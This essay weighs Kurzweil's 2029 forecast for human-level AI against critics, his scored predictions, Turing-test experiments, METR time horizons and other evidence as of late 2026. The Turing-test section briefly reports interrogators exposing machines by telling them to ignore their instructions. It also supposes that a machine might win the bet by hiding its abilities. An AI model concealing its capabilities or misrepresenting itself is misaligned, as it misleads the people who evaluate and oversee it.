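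This is why the hardware formula has no counterpart for software. The hardware formula uses a numerical target and a numerical rate of progress, and the logarithm shrinks any error in the target. Software progress has no agreed unit, and nobody knows how far away the goal is. Underestimating the number of missing ideas by a factor of two could double the wait, and a single idea that nobody has could delay the goal indefinitely. Kurzweil used the genome to argue for a limit on how complicated the brain's design could be. Even if that argument had worked, it would not have shown how quickly people could figure the design out.

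### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute in Seattle, made the best-known objection of this kind a year before the keynote. He and the computer scientist Mark Greaves wrote "The Singularity Isn't Near" for MIT Technology Review. The article disputed the date of 2045, but if machines will not reach the human level by then, they will not reach it by 2029 either.

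Allen and Greaves argued that progress in understanding the brain meets a "complexity brake". They wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They also argued that a perfect map of the brain would not be enough. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that simulating a bird's flight requires knowing how all the parts work together, as well as having a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy.

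AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) lists three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three would take too long. They noted that science advances irregularly, through discoveries that nobody can schedule, and saw no sign that it was speeding up exponentially.

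Kurzweil replied within a week or so. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of *The Singularity Is Near* apparently without reading the book, and had cited only an essay from 2001. The complaint was reasonable, since the book has much more about software and the brain than the essay does.

His more substantial points were about rates of progress. He cited a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also recalled that halfway through the Human Genome Project, critics had scoffed because researchers had sequenced only 1% of the genome. But output was doubling every year, so the project needed only about seven more doublings to finish.

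The first example shows that software can improve as fast as hardware, which many people doubted. But progress was measurable in both examples. A planning problem has a correct answer, so engineers can time how long a program takes to find it. The genome has a known length, so researchers could tell when they had sequenced 1% of it. Nobody could say in 2011 whether neuroscientists had understood 1% of the brain or a thousandth of that, so nobody could say whether seven doublings would be enough.

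Allen's case has the same weakness. AI Impacts judged that he had not supported his claims about the pace of progress well enough for them to be evaluated, and that purely qualitative evidence makes it hard to say what will or won't happen by a given date. His argument is also much stronger on the first two routes than on the third. A complexity brake on neuroscience would delay people who want to copy the brain, as Kurzweil did. It would not necessarily delay engineers who find a method that works, even if they don't understand brains or fully understand the method. On that route, Allen and Greaves argued little more than that AI research seemed a long way from success.

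### Grind, insight and the 95 forecasts

The day after the keynote, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke at the Summit about forecasts like Kurzweil's. He distinguished between predicting "grind" and predicting "insight". Grind is work that gets finished if enough people keep at it. For example, one can estimate when the next Michael Bay blockbuster will be ready from how long the earlier ones took, allowing for the usual delays. As an example of insight, which is harder to predict, Armstrong asked whether anyone in the room could guess when somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859 and was still unproved when he spoke.

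He complained that many AI forecasters predict insight while pretending to predict grind. His typical example was "Moore's law, hence AGI", in which forecasters argue that computers will match the brain in operations per second or number of synapses by some year, and will therefore be intelligent. The hardware growth is grind and fairly predictable, but the argument skips the hard part, which is how to make the machine intelligent.

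Armstrong did not name Kurzweil, and the crude form of his criticism doesn't fit Kurzweil, who did include a software step. But Kurzweil treated that step as grind too. Armstrong allowed that grind might be enough for one route to human-level AI, which is to slice up a brain, scan it and simulate the result on a computer. Yet when his colleague Anders Sandberg ran simulations of when this might succeed, the dates were spread across the whole century. Kurzweil planned to extract the brain's principles and build something better, which needs more insight than copying does.

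The talk also drew on 257 predictions about AI, going back to the 1950s, that researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected. Of these, 95 were specific enough for Armstrong to assign each a median date for human-level AI, though he admitted that this was somewhat subjective. The dates varied widely, with typical pairs 20 years apart. About a third were 15 to 25 years after the prediction, too far off for anyone to prove the forecaster wrong soon. Predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

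In October 2012, 2029 was 17 years away, squarely inside the suspicious range. However, the pattern is most damning for people who keep moving the date, and Kurzweil had not. His forecast was 30 years ahead when he first made it and 24 years ahead in 2005. Armstrong also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no real evidence for it. (Kurzweil would turn 81 in 2029.)

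Armstrong told the audience that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date, and they agreed that this was an error. Several people, including Kurzweil, were counted in both groups.

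When Armstrong redid the analysis by profession, the groups differed. Of the predictions by people working on artificial general intelligence, 54% were for 10 to 25 years ahead, against 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. This removes the evidence that experts' predictions are no different from other people's, but it does not show that any group is better at predicting. People may choose to work on general intelligence because they already think it is close.

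The correction doesn't affect the rest of Armstrong's talk. He argued for less certainty in both directions, because a crucial insight might also come tomorrow. Asked for his own view, he gave an 80% range of something like 5 to 100 years, which drew a laugh. That range, 2017 to 2112, includes 2029, so Armstrong had no objection to the date as a possibility. He objected to the confidence with which people name a single year.

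Vinge was bolder and repeated his old deadline. "I would be surprised if it doesn't happen by 2030," he told Mic, meaning the singularity itself and not just human-level AI. This seems at odds with his view that the numbers behind such dates are highly dubious and the software unknown. But he was not relying on AI alone, and his talk described several other routes to superhuman intelligence. These included people who can use their computers almost as quickly as their own memory, and the combined intelligence of the internet and its hundreds of millions of users. He thought there was a good chance that the internet route would get there first. Having several routes makes an early singularity more likely, but it also makes it harder to say what would count as one.

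### Kurzweil's record

Armstrong had also told the Summit that experts judge well when they get feedback, which people who predict the arrival of AI almost never get. Kurzweil was an exception, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019 as well as 2029.

Kurzweil reviewed the 2009 list twice in 2010. He first counted 108 predictions and scored 102 as correct or essentially correct. Later that year he counted 147 and scored 127 that way, or 86%. "Essentially correct" included technologies he expected within another year or two.

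Armstrong and colleagues got a very different result. They divided the same predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers each work through them in a random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 that they could not classify. About 43% were true or weakly true. A second group of volunteers, recruited through a website without randomisation, was harsher and rated 57% false or weakly false.

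Some of the gap comes from how people count predictions. If four statements depend on one technology that failed, a reader who scores each statement separately records four failures where Kurzweil might record one. Scoring statements separately can also help him. One volunteer, commenting under *Assessing Kurzweil*, complained about having to mark a forecast of intelligent long-distance roads as false and then give credit for the next sentence, which said local roads would still be mostly conventional. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put the success rate at only 10 to 20%.

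Wording explains more of the difference. Kurzweil had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. In his review, he argued that phones and laptops with multi-core processors each contained several computers, so the prediction would soon be true and arguably already was. Few readers in 1999 would have understood it that way. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* also found the predictions hard to score. The volunteers may have got some facts wrong, since not everyone knows what is already on the market, but such errors are unlikely to explain a difference of 40 percentage points.

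Armstrong and colleagues thought 43% was impressive for specific predictions made ten years ahead. They were less impressed by how Kurzweil marked his own predictions, which suggested that he does not learn much from his misses, and they advised readers to trust his model of exponential computing more than his judgement. This seems right, but it weakens the case for 2029, because the model covers the hardware, while his forecast for the software rests mostly on judgement.

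The 2019 predictions were less accurate. In 2020 Armstrong published a larger exercise in which 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated about a quarter true or weakly true and about half plainly false. All of them rejected five statements, mostly about virtual reality, such as phone calls that routinely include three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

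Some readers suspected that Kurzweil's predictions would come true later than he expected. A constant ten-year delay would move 2029 to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, a 30-year forecast from 1999 comes due in 2059. But a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed in 2020 that his predictions about software, including speech recognition and machine translation, had held up much better than those about hardware and biology, where he had overestimated how much would change. Many of the software predictions had come true only in the previous few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have made them in 1999 by extrapolating trends in the methods of the time.

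## What had come true by December 2026

Kurzweil's predictions about AI from around the time of the keynote were likewise on course in December 2026, while his predictions about medicine and manufacturing from the same period had failed or were far behind.

| Prediction | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Met for short tests, on course for the bet with Kapor |
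| Machines reach the human level | 2029 | On course |
| The software comes from reverse-engineering the brain | Mid-2020s | Failed |
| 3D printing takes off and goods become an information technology | "Soon" | Failed |
| Medicine adds a year of life every year | 2037 | Not yet due, far behind the necessary pace |
| Tiny devices link the neocortex to the cloud | 2030s | Not yet due |
| The singularity | 2045 | Not yet due |

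### The bet with Mitch Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor is right that none will, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil is right. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) set out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are much stricter than anything Turing described. Three judges exchange typed messages with one computer and three people. Each judge spends two hours with each of the four, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

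1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank equals or beats those of at least two of the three people.

Because of the second condition, even a machine that nobody could tell apart from a person would fail some trials by chance. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass. A committee with one member from each side and a third from the middle ground will have to decide that number.

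Nobody seems to have held an official session yet, so the bet is still open. Kurzweil can call one early if he raises the money for it, and the final session is due in 2029. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), Barnett put the question to users of the forecasting site Metaculus. The combined forecast of 525 users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

Kurzweil has not relied on a lenient version of the Turing test to claim he was right. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed the test. Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also said 15 minutes of conversation would not be enough.

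### Passing the short version

The best evidence on shorter tests comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who first released their results in 2025. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. An interrogator who was only guessing would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

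When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators judged it, rather than the actual person, to be the human in 73% of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56% with the same instructions. With only a basic prompt to pass as human, GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa-3.1 scored 38%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, scored 23%, so the interrogators were not simply guessing.

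These results count against Kapor's main argument that people learn from experience and a computer cannot make up for its lack of experience by reading. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to expose a machine, probably because people have written so much about those experiences. Interrogators did better when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions.

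Even so, the study does not settle the bet. Its interrogators had five minutes, while the bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate. The median conversation contained eight messages. Most interrogators made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The committee's judges would presumably be more thorough.

Jones and Bergen tested a longer time limit in a second experiment, with 396 games of 15 minutes each. GPT-5 scored 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. LLaMa was the only language model in both experiments, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Among online workers, LLaMa's score fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either drop alone could easily be chance, but the drops could also mean that more time helps the interrogator, in which case two hours might help a great deal. Jones and Bergen suggest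 that tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a smaller experiment in Finnish, tested whether a less widely spoken language would expose the machine. The language did not expose it, and judges were right in 17 of their 36 final verdicts, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. But with so few games, the judges could have had a modest ability to spot the machine that the results did not show.

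Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence, since the models succeeded partly by making human mistakes. Kurzweil's rules don't require the computer or the people to tell the truth about themselves, so a machine might win him the bet by hiding much of what it can do.

### How close AI is to the human level

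Work that machines can do openly is a better test of the broader prediction. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon on METR's largely software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

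In 2012 Kurzweil had no unit for measuring progress in software. Time horizons come close to being one, although their absolute values are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Because the horizons grow exponentially, an error of that size shifts a forecast by only about four months at the current pace, just as errors in estimates of the brain's capacity barely moved Kurzweil's hardware dates.

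If the doubling continued until the end of 2029, the horizon would pass 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. But this would apply only to the kind of task METR measures, at a 50% success rate. Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are probably the best starting point for an argument that 2029 is too early.

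Weaknesses of this kind have sometimes disappeared quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. At the time, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

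On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

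Armstrong had used this problem at the 2012 Summit as his example of an insight whose arrival nobody could predict. He was right about the timing, since nobody could tell from a time horizon of 27 hours that a model was about to settle a question mathematicians had failed to answer for 167 years. But the proof blurs his distinction between insight and grind. Engineers can plan a larger training run much as they can plan a film, and if the resulting model has insights, grind has produced them. The ideas that AI research still lacks might arrive the same way.

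How far this applies depends on the kind of idea. A computer can check a proof, so a model can fail thousands of times and keep trying. It may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and METR's results suggest that models are still poor at this sort of judgement.

### The remaining disagreement about dates

Mathematics was a major reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a revised AI forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, Patel had thought superintelligence would take at least most of a decade. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast set a higher standard than Kurzweil's for almost the same date.

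The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave 2040 as the median date for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. The economist John Quiggin is more sceptical. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) reposts a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book with the comment that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away.

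Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will speed up its own development, which is the clearest case of the law of accelerating returns. A METR study in November suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) took this as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. A shortage of computing power for experiments could slow research however much AI labour is available. If the pace has already doubled, though, the most pessimistic version of this objection is wrong.

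In September 2026 Kurzweil was still predicting human-level AI around 2029, according to *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from ma.hu. In November he told Fortune, in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done".

### The route that worked

Kurzweil expected the software to come from the brain. Instead, engineers got it from artificial neural networks, the approach he had rated less highly than his own. A network of this kind passes numbers through many layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable weight. Training consists of measuring the error L on some examples and nudging every weight w in the direction that reduces it:

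w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. This is gradient descent. For a language model the error is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the error falls from 2.3 to 0.7. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In each layer, the representation of a word draws on those of other words, and the network calculates from the words themselves how much weight to give each one.

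Kurzweil got several things right. Deep networks learn layers of abstraction. In image networks, early layers respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. A single general method works for text, images and sound, as he thought a single circuit did in the neocortex. Prediction is central to both his theory and these networks. A transformer given APPL, for example, will assign a high probability to E. He had also planned for his artificial brain to learn mostly by reading.

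Transformers work differently from the hierarchy Kurzweil described. Each of his recognizers stores one pattern, and the hierarchy grows one level at a time. In a transformer, gradient descent adjusts all the layers together, and a typical unit contributes to many unrelated patterns. No engineer decides what a layer should represent, which solved the problem Kurzweil had identified in his own models, whose connections were too fixed to build a hierarchy themselves.

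Training a language model also takes far more data than a child gets. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person reading day and night more than 80,000 years. Marcus had asked for a working computer model, and there are now many. They show that a general learning method can produce intelligent behaviour, but they don't show that the neocortex uses the method Kurzweil described.

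His emphasis on hardware has held up better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, found that a language model's error falls steadily as the computing power used to train it grows, by roughly 11% for each tenfold increase. More computing power therefore led to better software fairly predictably, without any breakthrough in brain science. Allen and Greaves had argued least against this route.

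The closest thing to a direct trial of Kurzweil's ideas was Smart Reply, the Google feature that suggests short answers to emails. An earlier version used a network that read messages and wrote replies one word at a time. Kurzweil's team replaced it with a system described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017), by Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, including Kurzweil. Its networks turned the message and each possible reply into lists of numbers, and scored each pair by the dot product of the two lists. Training raised the scores of replies that people had sent and lowered the scores of others. The new system matched the quality of the older one with a small fraction of the computation.

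Kurzweil and his colleague Brian Strope described the design on Google's research blog as a hierarchy of modules, in terms close to the book's. But the modules were neural networks trained by gradient descent. The trial therefore supports hierarchy as a way to save computation and provides no evidence for the 100-neuron recognizer. Other researchers at Google published the transformer paper a month after the Smart Reply paper.

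### 3D printing and longevity

Kurzweil predicted a boom in 3D printing. The consultancy Wohlers Associates estimates that the industry's revenue grew from $2.2 billion in 2012 to $14.7 billion in 2024, doubling about every four and a half years. If revenue had doubled every year, as Kurzweil expected of information technologies, it would have reached about $9 trillion. Manufacturers print hearing aids, dental moulds and some aircraft parts, but most households don't own a 3D printer and buy their goods from shops. Each printed object still needs material and hours of machine time, even though its design file costs almost nothing to copy.

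In 2012 Kurzweil predicted longevity escape velocity within 25 years, which means by 2037. He has since brought the date forward. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) quotes his 2024 book as giving "around 2030" for "the most diligent and informed people", and reports that he said 2032 in interviews in 2026. The book's prediction will be hard to check because nobody publishes life tables for that group.

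Life tables for the general population show little sign of longevity escape velocity, which requires remaining life expectancy to rise by a year every year. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, an American aged 65 could expect to live another 19.3 years in 2012 and 19.7 in 2024, a gain of about 12 days per year. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but progress was slow before it. Hopewell puts the usual gain at a few months per year, still well short of the year required.

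Kurzweil responds that AI will speed up progress by designing drugs and simulating their effects in hours, instead of the years that clinical trials take. This is more plausible than it was in 2012. But a simulation of ageing is only as accurate as our understanding of the biology, and researchers would need years of patient data to confirm that a treatment extends life by decades. Hopewell points out that even scientists who share Kurzweil's optimism tend to give later dates. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for longer lives, sees roughly a 50% chance of reaching escape velocity by the middle or end of the 2030s. George Church, a geneticist, has suggested 2050, when Kurzweil would be 102.
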